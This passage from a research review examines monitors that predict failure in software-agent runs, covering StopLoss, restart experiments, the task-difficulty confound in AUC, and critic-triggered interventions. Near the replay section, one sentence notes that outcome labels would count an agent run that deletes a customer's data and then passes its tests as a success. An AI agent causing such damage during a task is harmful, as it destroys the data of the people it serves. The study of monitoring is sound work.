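| Pham and colleagues | Improbable tokens, output length, repetition | Outcomes of past runs | Once, at a fixed step | 18–19% less wasted energy on SWE-bench Verified, under 5% of successes lost |
| Ruan and colleagues | Internal activations | Outcomes of past runs | After each of the first six rounds | 25–60% of generated tokens saved, about 10% of successes lost |
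| Liang and colleagues | The last three actions and results | Outcomes of past runs | Steps 5, 8, 11 and so on | Cost per success from 31% lower to 0.2% higher |
| Shi and colleagues | Behaviour, text, reference solution | Other agents' outcomes on the same tasks | After every step | 26% of steps saved on SWE-bench Verified, 95% of predictions right |
| Gill and colleagues | The whole sequence of actions and results | Labelled attempts at the same task | After every step | 16–20% of steps saved on two of three benchmarks |
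| Guo and colleagues | The current patch and a similar past fix | Summaries of successful fixes | After edits, tests and finished patches | Total cost 19–55% lower, almost no loss of solved tasks |

### How StopLoss works

Liang and colleagues published StopLoss in October 2026. Their evaluation is unusually useful to an operator because it counts against the monitor both the computation it uses and every run it stops that would have succeeded.

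The monitor's training data consist of *windows* from finished runs on 4,867 tasks. Each window contains the step number and the three most recent actions with their results, cut to fit within 1,600 tokens. If the run failed, all its windows get the label "abort". If it succeeded, windows from the last two steps get "deliver" and earlier ones get "continue". Nobody has to judge individual steps to assign these labels.

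Many of these labels don't reflect the quality of the step itself. If an agent opens the right file at step 5 and goes wrong at step 30, step 5 is still labelled "abort". But successful runs contain similar windows labelled "continue", so the model learns to score an uninformative window at roughly the overall failure rate. A window gets a high score only if windows like it come mostly from failing runs.

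Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a seven-billion-parameter open-weight model on 61,315 windows. At each check, every copy reads the current window and assigns probabilities to the three labels. The failure score is the average probability of "abort" across the five copies. Because the copies don't write out reasoning, a check costs only about $0.00024.

The monitor checks each run at step 5 and every three steps after that. On runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, its AUC at step 5 was already about 0.64 on both benchmarks, versus less than 0.5 for the same monitor model without the training. All runs have taken the same number of steps at that check, so the score has to reflect more than elapsed time.

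Liang and colleagues set the threshold using the highest score in each of 90 successful runs. They aimed to stop no more than 5% of successful runs, which allows four of the 90, so they put the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these scores, at 0.876.

The monitor scored one recorded run at 0.894 at step 17, when the agent was still investigating nested sums. That run failed, and stopping it would have avoided $0.225 of its $0.306 cost. Another failing run never scored above 0.55, because its local tests passed and the agent reported that it was ready to finish. A third scored 0.955 at step 20, while the agent was struggling with a terminal that echoed its keystrokes, but the run went on to pass.

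### StopLoss against frontier-model judges

The evaluation covers two agents, one based on GPT-5.6 Luna and one on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on SWE-bench Verified and three Python projects from SWE-bench Pro. The Sonnet runs had their own threshold, set from successful Sonnet runs. For comparison, three general-purpose models from the agent's family acted as judges. They read the same windows at the same steps, reasoned about them and estimated the chance of failure. Each judge's threshold was set by the same method.

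| Benchmark and agent | Successes stopped by StopLoss | Failures stopped by StopLoss | Cost per success with StopLoss | Cost per success with the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% | +8.4% to +116.8% |
| Verified, Sonnet | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% | +10.3% to +34.7% |
| Pro, Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% | 0.0% to +59.3% |
| Pro, Sonnet | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% | −29.0% to −17.2% |

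StopLoss had a lower cost per success than every judge in all four settings, but the individual results are less solid than that suggests. The 4.5% saving in the first row comes from nine stops. Across all of Liang and colleagues' Luna runs on Verified, three runs accounted for about two thirds of the cost that correct stops avoided, so a few different outcomes could have changed the result considerably. In the second row, the monitor never stopped a run and only added its own small cost. In the third, most of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

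On the Pro tasks with Sonnet, the choice between StopLoss and the judge Claude Opus 5 depends on what the operator wants. The judge lowered the cost per success by 26.5%, slightly less than StopLoss, but it kept 95.3% of the successes, compared with 91.6% for StopLoss, and caught 31% of the failures, compared with 20%.

### When monitoring pays for itself

Suppose that running every task to the end costs *C* in total and produces *S* successes, so each success costs *C* ÷ *S*. A monitor changes three things. Its stops avoid a share *g* of the running cost, its checks add a share *m*, and its false stops remove a share *r* of the successes. The total cost becomes *C* × (1 − *g* + *m*) and the number of successes becomes *S* × (1 − *r*), so

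new cost per success ÷ old cost per success = (1 − *g* + *m*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

The result is below 1 only if the top of the fraction is smaller than the bottom, which gives the break-even condition described earlier:

*g* > *m* + *r*

On SWE-bench Verified with the Sonnet agent, Claude Opus 5 was by far the best monitor at ranking runs, but it failed this test because its checks were too expensive. Its AUC between windows at similar levels of spending was 0.747, compared with 0.561 for StopLoss. Its stops saved 16.0% of the running cost and lost 4.3% of the successes, but its checks cost 44.9% as much as the runs. Each solved task therefore became 34.7% more expensive: (1 − 0.160 + 0.449) ÷ (1 − 0.043) = 1.347.

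If the checks had been free, the same stops would have made each solved task about 12% cheaper. The monitoring bill was 44.9% of the running cost and would have had to fall to 11.7% to break even. An operator could try to reach that level by calling the judge less often, for example only when a small monitor gives a high score, but Liang and colleagues compared only judges that read every scheduled window.

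Whether a monitor saves money depends as much on the cost of the agent as on the cost of the judge. The 425 Luna runs on Verified cost $28.44 in total, and the checks by one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $33.20, so stopping runs early could not have saved enough to cover the checks. StopLoss's checks cost $0.44.

Liang and colleagues calculate that even StopLoss's saving on those runs would vanish if monitoring cost about 3.8 times as much relative to the runs. They charged all input at full price, but providers often discount text that the model has already processed. Agents reread their history at every step, so such discounts would probably lower the cost of the runs more than the cost of monitoring, and the saving would shrink.

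The break-even condition also assumes that each lost success is worth *C* ÷ *S*, the average cost of producing one, which was about 9 cents for Luna on Verified. The reported figures imply that StopLoss saved about $1.55 there after the cost of its own checks and lost three fixes, a saving of 52 cents per lost fix. If the fixes were worth $20 each, as in the earlier example, the operator would have given up $60 of work to save $1.55, unless a second attempt could recover it.

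A rule can therefore have a lower cost per success and still be one that few developers would want. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, stopping without retrieval cut the cost per solved task by about 51%, compared with 28% for the full method, but it solved about a sixth fewer tasks. An operator with a fixed list of bugs to fix would need a separate limit on lost successes.

### Why one threshold gave 1.0% and 27.8% false stops

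StopLoss stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, using the same agent and the same threshold of 0.876. The target was 5%. The monitor ranked runs about equally well on both benchmarks, with AUCs of 0.622 and 0.614.

Longer runs can't explain much of the difference in false-stop rates between Pro and Verified. Liang and colleagues suggest they are part of the reason, since each additional check is another chance to cross the threshold. But successful runs had a median of 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, which means four checks instead of three. If checks were independent, a 1% false-stop rate over three checks would mean about 0.33% per check, and it would take nearly 100 checks to reach 27.8%. The agent's 100-turn limit allowed only about 32.

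The other explanation they offer, a shift in the scores themselves, fits better. If every run on Pro scored somewhat higher than a similar run on Verified, the AUC would stay the same, but many more runs would cross a fixed threshold. The share of failures stopped would also rise, as it did, from 5.0% to 43.5%. The false stop over a misbehaving terminal suggests how such a shift could arise. If a project's tools often produce confusing output, even its successful runs will contain many windows that look like failure.

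The Sonnet runs show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with no false stops on Verified and 8.4% on Pro. Liang and colleagues had set that threshold on a mixture of the two benchmarks. A threshold set this way can meet its target on average but be too strict for one kind of task and too lenient for another.

The remedy is to set the threshold on successful runs from the project where the monitor will be used, but a new project lacks this data. Ruan and colleagues calculate the minimum number of runs needed. If a finished monitor stops none of *n* new successful runs, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that it will let at least a share of 0.05^(1/*n*) of successful runs continue. A claim of 98% requires at least 149 successful runs and a claim of 99% requires at least 299, however good the monitor is. The operator has to repeat the check on new runs after any change that shifts the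 scores.

Ruan and colleagues' gates become more cautious when data is scarce, and a gate stops nothing if there are too few successful runs to support a setting. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the smallest model succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs, and the gates saved between 2% and 4% of tokens. This caution protects against having too little data, but not against new tasks that differ from the old ones.

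### What replay cannot show

Replaying recorded runs is a fair way to test a rule that only halts runs. The monitor does not affect a run before stopping it, so a live run would have been the same up to that point, and the recording shows what would have happened without the stop.

Testing on recorded runs can't show what a replacement run would have achieved. Ruan and colleagues count the tokens their gates save, but leave open whether spending those tokens on new attempts would solve more tasks. If it would, a conclusion based on cost per success could be reversed. The 40 good Luna runs that StopLoss stopped on Pro would matter much less if a second attempt usually succeeded. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* pairs its monitor with restarts for this reason.

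The training labels have a similar gap. Liang and colleagues note that a run labelled "abort" might have recovered if it had continued differently. A hint about the mobile app might have saved the login agent's run, but the recording contains no such hint, so replay can't compare halting the agent with giving it a hint.

Most of these results also omit delay. StopLoss's five copies take about one second of GPU time per check, but Liang and colleagues didn't measure how long an agent would wait in practice. Ruan and colleagues propose software for reading activations during live runs, but didn't measure its delay or its cost in dollars. The software has to write the activations to shared storage and currently works only with one of its speed optimisations switched off.

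Replaying recorded runs also can't show how using a monitor would change the agent. Gill and colleagues used recorded training runs to estimate how much compute each threshold would save, but they had to train models to find out how much wrong predictions would reduce the models' skill.

The outcome labels also do not account for harm, so a run that deletes a customer's data and then passes its tests counts as a success that should not be interrupted.

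## Whether monitors detect a failing attempt or a hard task

Most of the monitors tested in replay ranked failing runs above successful ones more often than chance would. They may have detected that an attempt was going wrong, or only that the task was hard. An operator deciding whether to restart a run needs to know which, because a fresh attempt can rescue a run that went badly by chance but rarely helps with a task that the agent almost always fails.

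### How a monitor can score well without watching the run

The table shows ten invented runs, five on each of two tasks. The monitor gives each run a risk score equal to the task's failure rate, regardless of what the agent does.

| Task | Outcomes of five attempts | Risk score for every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a message on the login page | Pass, pass, fail, pass, pass | 20% |
| Add a new way to log in | Fail, fail, fail, pass, fail | 80% |

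These runs form 25 pairs of one failure and one success. The monitor ranks 16 pairs correctly because all four failures at the harder task score above all four successes at the easier one. It ranks one pair wrongly and ties on the eight pairs from the same task. Counting each tie as half a correct pair, its AUC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.80, but its within-task AUC is 0.5.

A trigger set at 50% would stop all five attempts at the harder task, including the one that succeeds. Restarting them would rarely help, since a new attempt has only a one in five chance of succeeding. The trigger would not stop the failed attempt at the easier task, where a restart would probably succeed.

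The usual AUC hides this problem because it mixes two kinds of comparison:

overall AUC = *w* × within-task AUC + (1 − *w*) × between-task AUC

Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs attempted the same task. It is 8 in 25 in the example but shrinks as the number of tasks grows. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that *w* was at most 0.07% in its main collections of agent runs. At 0.07%, going from guessing to perfectly ranking attempts at the same task would raise a monitor's overall AUC by about 0.0003.

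If a collection includes several agents, recognising the agent helps too. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a formula that treats every task as equally difficult still reaches an AUC of 0.715 because it includes an estimate of each agent's ability.

### 147,002 runs in *Continue or Restart?*

Srinivasan and colleagues used 147,002 public recordings to test whether monitors can tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. The recordings cover four settings: the OpenHands harness with Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, and the SWE-agent harness with Qwen3.5. Repeated attempts at a task mostly ended the same way, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.82. Only tasks with both successes and failures can contribute to a within-task AUC, but the largest setting had 1,737 such tasks at 20,000 tokens.

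They tried four kinds of predictor, always on software projects absent from the training data:

- a formula based on simple features of the bug report and counts of the agent's actions, such as files inspected, repeated commands, edits and tests
- a classifier that used embeddings of the bug report, the agent's first turn and the first tool result
- a formula fitted only to differences between successful and failed attempts at the same task
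- a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on pairs of one success and one failure at the same task

The formula with action counts made predictions at seven points between 5,000 and 60,000 tokens. In the largest setting, OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder, its results were:

| Tokens so far | Within-task AUC | Runs still active |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.50 | Nearly all |
| 20,000 | About 0.50 | Nearly all |
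| 30,000 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 0.56 | 23% |

In the other three settings, within-task AUC was still indistinguishable from chance at 40,000 tokens.

Training on pairs from the same task did not help. At 20,000 tokens, the formula fitted this way scored 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.51), and the language model also scored 0.50 (0.48 to 0.51). These intervals rule out all but a very weak signal for these predictors. The predictors did no better on easy tasks, where one might expect failures to come from avoidable early mistakes.

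For comparison, Srinivasan and colleagues built a predictor whose only input was the success rate of other attempts at the same task. At 5,000 tokens, its overall AUC was 0.97, and its within-task AUC was 0.50 by construction. Adding counts of the agent's early actions changed neither figure.

The agents had already done a lot of work by 20,000 tokens, when 87.5% of active runs in the largest setting had run a test. By the end, successful and failed attempts differed in how much of the reference fix's location the agent had edited, with a within-task AUC of 0.62. This measure separates the attempts only moderately, because an agent can edit the right lines and still get them wrong, and computing it requires the correct solution.

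### Why restarting lost to continuing

To test how useful such a monitor is in practice, Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate restarts at 20,000 tokens. They scored each run with the action-count formula and replaced each restarted run with a randomly chosen recording of another attempt at the same task. The original run and its replacement shared one token budget.

With a budget of 75,000 tokens, the replacement has 55,000 left. If it needs 50,000 to succeed, it finishes at a combined 70,000. If it needs 60,000, it runs out at 75,000 and counts as a failure, although an original run of the same length would have finished with 15,000 to spare. For a given run, the expected gain from restarting is therefore

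chance that another attempt succeeds within 55,000 tokens − chance that this run succeeds within 75,000

Suppose 50% of attempts at a task succeed within 75,000 tokens and 30% succeed within 55,000. A restart with 55,000 tokens left then succeeds 30% of the time, while an average run that continues succeeds 50% of the time. Restarting improves the odds only for runs whose own chance of success has dropped below 30%, which a monitor with a within-task AUC of 0.50 identifies no better than chance.

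The table compares the results of restarting the lowest-scoring half of active runs with those of restarting a random half. The figures for the random half were calculated from the reported differences.

| Setting | Solved by continuing | Solved with lowest-scoring half restarted | Solved with random half restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
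| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

In the SWE-agent setting, restarts guided by the monitor beat random restarts by 1.98 percentage points, even though the monitor could hardly rank attempts at the same task. The gain came from which tasks were restarted.

Suppose half the runs are on an easy task, where continuing succeeds 80% of the time and restarting 50%. The other half are on a hard task, where continuing succeeds 10% of the time and restarting 4%. If every run continues, 45% succeed. If a random half are restarted, 36% succeed. If a monitor restarts only the runs on the hard task, 42% succeed. The monitor does six points better than random restarts because restarting lowers the success rate less on the hard task, but it still does worse than letting every run continue.

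Srinivasan and colleagues separate the two effects exactly, with one term for the benefit of restarting some tasks more often than others and another for the benefit of choosing the right attempts within a task. For SWE-agent, the choice of tasks accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points. The choice of attempts contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points across the four settings.

Restarting hard tasks can also do more damage than restarting at random, as it did with Qwen3-Coder and MiniMax-M2.5. This happens when attempts at easy tasks are short, because a replacement then usually has time to finish and restarting an easy task loses little.

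The full comparison covered 224 combinations of setting, token budget, threshold and restart type (guided or random). In 216 of them, continuing without interruption was at least as good as restarting on both solve rate and average token use, and better on at least one. Another seven were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarting solved 0.0033 percentage points more tasks but used 376 more tokens per run.

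The total of 216 makes the result look a little stronger than it is, because half of the combinations had budgets of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens. Restarting left only 10,000 or 30,000 of these, too few for at least 91% of runs to finish. But continuing also did better in 111 of the 112 combinations with budgets of 75,000 or 100,000. Restart schedules such as Luby's rely on some attempts finishing quickly, and few of these attempts did. Each new attempt also had to explore the code again, so restarting often used more tokens and solved fewer tasks. For SWE-agent, the guided policy in the table averaged 69,930 tokens per run, compared with 68,100 for continuing.

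When Srinivasan and colleagues removed the token limit, guided and random restarts solved almost the same share of tasks, differing by at most 0.20 points in any setting. These replays tested a weak monitor that could restart a run only once, at 20,000 tokens, so they don't rule out gains from a better monitor or a later decision.

### Tests of published monitors

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran several existing monitors on repeated attempts at the same tasks. EarlyEval, which Shi, Sun and colleagues built to shorten benchmarks, reached an overall AUC of up to 0.72 from the task alone, before the agent acted, but its within-task AUC was exactly 0.50. That figure stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the next five steps and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run. Dubey's monitor, which looks for departures from healthy behaviour, reached a within-task AUC of 0.55 to 0.57, but only late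 in the run.

They also trained probes on the activations of two open-weight models, using ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks. Within-task AUC over the first ten turns averaged 0.51 for both models, which is close to chance, although the activations contained plenty of information about which project the agent was working on and how long the history was. Three simple measures of length gave a higher overall AUC than the best probe but were almost useless for ranking attempts at the same task.

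Their study explains how evaluations can make early prediction look easier than it is. Many evaluations check a run after a fixed fraction of its steps, such as 25%, but that point depends on the run's final length. A monitor with access to the step count therefore has information about that length. One monitor's AUC was 0.63 at the 25% mark and 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of history.

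The signal was stronger for weaker agents. Across 17 models doing office, coding and other tasks, the within-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, but if the pattern holds, monitors tested on small models will look better than they would on current ones.

These results are not fully independent of those from *Continue or Restart?*, because the two studies share a co-author and use the same 67,074 runs by OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder. On those runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUC between 0.49 and 0.50 over the first twenty turns. On 80,036 runs by SWE-agent with older Llama models, the AUC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty.

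### The same confound in mathematical reasoning

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reports similar results in mathematics. Earlier research had found that a model's activations after only four tokens of reasoning could predict whether it would solve a problem. Bulut closely reconstructed that experiment with 128 problems and 256 recorded attempts at each. The probe's overall AUC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare.

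The probe's overall AUC fell to 0.586 by the sixteenth token, which was no longer clearly above chance. Bulut concludes that the probe had picked up traces of the question, which faded as the model wrote more. A signal about the attempt itself would more likely grow stronger as the attempt went on.

Bulut did find some information about individual attempts, but mostly in three of the 22 problems, and the model rarely failed those three. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered without reasoning first. The frequent failures on hard problems showed no such sign. So a monitor may be able to catch an occasional careless attempt at an easy task, which is the kind of failure a restart is most likely to fix.

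In a separate experiment with two small models, Bulut compared continuing an attempt with starting again, using the same total number of tokens for each. Continuing did better in all nine exact comparisons, typically by about 31 percentage points. But Bulut selected these attempts because at least three quarters of their continuations from the last measured point succeeded. The results therefore show that a good partial solution saves tokens, but not whether an operator should continue an attempt that is going badly.

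### Studies with one run per task

Many monitor evaluations include only one run per task. With no pairs from the same task, *w* is zero and within-task AUC is undefined, so the test can't be applied to these studies. In StopLoss, for example, Liang and colleagues recorded each agent once on each task. They controlled for spending by comparing windows at similar cost, but an agent can spend the same amount on a hard task as on an easy one, so StopLoss may detect failing attempts, hard tasks or both.

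Ruan and colleagues had the data for the test, with eight attempts at each TextCraft task and four at each WebShop task. They kept all attempts at a task on the same side of the train-test split, which prevents a probe from memorising particular tasks. The probe could still learn what hard tasks have in common, and this could raise the reported AUCs because they compare runs across tasks. The probes outperformed simple behavioural measures from the first round, so it would be useful to know how much of that advantage remains when comparing attempts at the same task.

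A weaker test needs only one run per model on each task. If many models have attempted the same tasks, a researcher can estimate each task's difficulty from the other models' results and check whether the monitor adds any predictive information. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, did this for seven recent models, each with one run on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Their difficulty estimate, based on 16 other models, had an AUC of 0.92. Monitors that read the first 20 steps scored about 0.62, and adding them to the difficulty estimate and the model's identity did not improve predictions in any of 18 versions.

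They also compared pairs of runs by different models on the same task. The monitors correctly identified the failing run in about 68% of pairs when the generally weaker model had failed, but in only 42% when the stronger one had. A monitor that judged the run itself should exceed 50% in both cases. These monitors seem to have recognised the weaker models from their behaviour, without being given their names.

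Assunção also co-authored both coding studies above, so much of the critical evidence comes from one research group. The method is easy to check, however, because the recordings are public.

### Later decisions, richer signals and saved work

A monitor could wait before raising alarms, because signals that distinguish failing from successful attempts at the same task tend to strengthen later in a run. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang and colleagues raise no alarms in the first 20 steps. But waiting leaves less of the run to save. By 60,000 tokens in the largest setting of *Continue or Restart?*, 77% of runs had already finished, and the monitor's predictions about the rest were still close to chance.

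A richer signal might appear sooner. Wang and colleagues train their monitor on test progress as well as final outcomes, and partly on pairs of attempts at the same task. Its inputs are the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. At a false-stop target of 15%, removing those steps lowered the share of failures it caught from 58% to 45%, so the steps do add information. Some of that information could still reflect the task's difficulty, such as a confusing error message that any attempt would meet. The data include 11 runs per task, which is enough to calculate a within-task AUC, but the main results pool all tasks.

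The restart results suggest that task difficulty matters a great deal. At a false-stop target of 25%, the reported percentages imply that the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. After a cold restart, 23 of the 114 succeeded and 22 of the 80 failed, for a net gain of one solved run. A fresh attempt succeeded 73% of the time after a false stop but only 20% after a correct one. Most of the failures the monitor caught were therefore on tasks where a restart rarely helped.

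Robots may offer a stronger early signal than coding agents do. *EgoOddball* (2026) tested predictors on a task with a toy carrot, a quarter of the way through the allotted time. A predictor that received only the task and elapsed time had an AUC of 0.50, and adding the robot's state and actions raised it to 0.79. The test had just 64 runs, and some may have been harder than others because their starting configurations varied.

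The third reply is to change what happens after a stop. Wang and colleagues' agents solved 71.8% of tasks when restarts kept the old run's edits, compared with 66.8% with cold restarts and 66.6% without interruption. Keeping the edits makes false stops less harmful, so a monitor with a weak within-task signal may still be useful.

### When a difficulty estimate is useful

Knowing that a task is hard is most useful before the run starts, when an operator can choose a different agent, set a larger budget or work on something else. On the 7,102 tasks that Qwen3.5 attempted with both harnesses, it solved 47.3% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with OpenHands. This 14-point gap is far larger than any improvement over random restarts that the monitor in *Continue or Restart?* achieved.

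Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how much an operator could gain by choosing tasks well. With a limit of two million tokens for 500 coding tasks, taking the tasks in turn solved 53. A policy that favoured tasks that needed few tokens and that another model had often solved reached 162, close to the 173 achieved with perfect knowledge of the success rates. In a second experiment, stopping runs early based on a monitor's output did no better than taking tasks in turn, and adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy did not improve it.

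They then simulated better monitors. With a budget of ten million tokens, early stopping increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84. With five million tokens, the threshold was about 0.93. The monitors they tested early in a run reached 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds apply to an operator who can move on to an easier task. The thresholds also depend on records of each task's average token use, which a team working on new bugs would not have.

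Estimating the difficulty of a new task is harder. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) predicts agents' success from features of the project, the bug report and the reference fix, but nobody has the fix in advance. In *Continue or Restart?*, simple features of the bug report gave an overall AUC of only 0.57, and adding the first 20,000 tokens of the run raised it to 0.61. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that stopping hard tasks midway wastes tokens that a check before the run would have saved. That is true if the operator can recognise a hard task in advance, but otherwise it may be reasonable to use the first part of the run to find out whether the task is hard.

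Halting a run without replacing it can save money even if the monitor detects only that the task is hard. In Shi and Assunção's data, all seven models failed the same 64 of the 500 tasks, which accounted for 45% of all failures. An operator who could identify those tasks could halt every run on them without losing any successes.

A developer who needs one particular bug fixed can't switch to an easier one. Shi and Assunção suggest getting a person's help when the task is hard, using a stronger model when the agent is weak, and retrying when the run was bad. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, they attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the task's difficulty and 42% to differences between runs by the same model. Retries could therefore have helped those agents considerably, but a monitor that recognises only difficulty would trigger retries on the tasks where they are least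 likely to work.

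## Experiments in which an estimate triggers an intervention

Any response to an alarm other than a halt changes the rest of the run, so researchers have to carry it out and see how the run ends. In these experiments, the response has mattered at least as much as the estimate's accuracy.

### Recovered failures and disrupted successes

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether a run would fail. The critic's AUC was 0.94 on tasks absent from its training data. They used it to interrupt live runs whenever its predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, up to three times per run. In one version, the harness undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the harness left the action in place and warned the agent that it might lead to failure.

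The experiments tested three models on HotPotQA, GAIA (assistant tasks that require browsing and other tools), and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The ranges below cover versions with and without a recalibrated critic.

| Benchmark and model | Solved without the critic | Solved with undoing | Solved with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3–54.7% | 49.7–51.3% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7–70.3% | 66.7–67.3% |
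| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0–38.5% | 34.7–36.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 12.2–14.5% | 8.9–10.0% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–27.8% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3–16.7% | 12.2–14.4% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–7.9% | 7.8–8.6% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.0–15.8% | 13.4–15.3% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.8–16.6% | 15.3–16.5% |

Even with its best setting, MiniMax lost about 26 percentage points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld.

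A simple count explains how an accurate critic can do damage. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention recovers, and *d* the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate then changes by

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

This is positive when *p* × (*r* + *d*) is greater than *d*, so intervening helps only if

*p* > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

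In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, Qwen solved 58 tasks on its own. Intervening fixed 7 of the 42 failures (17%) but turned 11 of the 58 successes (19%) into failures, so Qwen solved four fewer tasks. At these rates, intervening would help only if Qwen failed more than 53% of tasks on its own, and it failed 42%.

ALFWorld is much harder for these models. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Intervening disrupted more than half of the successes but still helped, because there were so few of them. The gain was 0.893 × 12% − 0.107 × 56%, or about 4.7 points.

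The pilot was less conclusive than these figures suggest. The figures match 150 runs, three per task, with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. If the intervention had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. On the full set of 202 tasks, Qwen's success rate without the critic was only 5.8%. Given the pilot's values of *r* and *d*, undoing actions should have raised that rate by about 8 points. It raised it by between 1 and 2, so the effect was in the direction the pilot predicted but much smaller.

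When all three rates come from the same runs, the condition only means that recoveries outnumber disruptions. A team can use it for prediction by applying *r* and *d* to tasks with a different failure rate, but this works only if both *r* and *d* stay roughly constant.

### Why the critic did damage

Vasudev and colleagues traced the disrupted successes to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Qwen, for example, immediately had the right answer when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, the agent started searching, the search triggered the critic again, and the agent used up its steps without answering. With MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

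When the critic could intervene only after step 5, the loss for Qwen on HotPotQA shrank to four points, which is small enough to be due to chance. But the same delay eliminated the gain on ALFWorld.

The AUC of 0.94 may also overstate how well the critic judged individual runs. It was measured on 21 test tasks, with runs by all three models pooled, so much of it could come from recognising hard tasks. On HotPotQA, interrupting Qwen at random steps as often as the critic did gave a success rate of 49%, close to the 51% with the critic in the same comparison. No threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 returned the agent's success rate to 57%.

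Even a perfect critic would not have helped much. Counting only interventions in runs that would otherwise fail, Vasudev and colleagues found that success on HotPotQA rose by 4 to 8 points. Most failing runs still failed after the harness undid an action.

### Predicting whether an intervention will help

An operator needs to forecast a run's chance of success both with and without the intervention. Suppose a warning would lower one run's chance of success from 20% to 15% and raise another's from 60% to 80%. A failure monitor would flag the first run, but only the second would benefit from the warning.

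This difference is hard to measure because two ordinary attempts at the same task can end differently by chance. Qwen solved 57% of HotPotQA tasks on one attempt and 68% on at least one of two. If both were ordinary attempts, running the agent again with no critic would turn about 19% of successes into failures, the same as the disruption rate in the example of 100 runs.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this luck by branching each run. They made the model's output deterministic, ran the agent to a chosen point, then continued from the same state with and without an intervention. The agent was Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld. In some runs, they replaced one observation with the one from two actions earlier. The intervention was a "refresh", in which the harness fetched a new observation of the surroundings and showed it to the agent.

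In the main set of 106 tasks, an immediate refresh, which reminds the agent what is in the room, recovered 17 runs and disrupted 10 when it followed an outdated observation. When the observation had been correct, the refresh recovered 2 runs and disrupted 6, so it can disrupt an agent that is doing well.

In a separate test, a full refresh recovered ten runs. Eight of those also recovered when the harness checked the environment but hid the result from the agent, so the new information was not the main reason the refresh helped. Some interventions may therefore work just by disrupting what the agent was doing.

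Xiao and colleagues used the paired outcomes to train a trigger that estimates three things: whether the agent has received a faulty observation, whether it will succeed if left alone, and whether it will succeed after a refresh. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, the trigger raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, recovering 11 runs and disrupting 2. It never intervened after a correct observation. A simpler trigger that only detected faulty observations, tuned to intervene about as often, recovered 6 runs and disrupted none. The difference of one percentage point between the two triggers could easily be chance. Three quarters of the test runs contained an artificial fault, probably far more than an ordinary harness would produce.

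Agents also correct many errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents resolved 725 of them, or 52%, often within a few steps. They resolved 55% on the desktop-oriented benchmark and 33% on the web benchmark, but the two benchmarks were run with different agents. In one web run, the agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake and reopened the airline's site. A monitor that intervened at every error would often have interrupted agents that were going to correct the error themselves. However, waiting is reasonable only when the error can't do lasting damage in the meantime.

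### Advice to the agent

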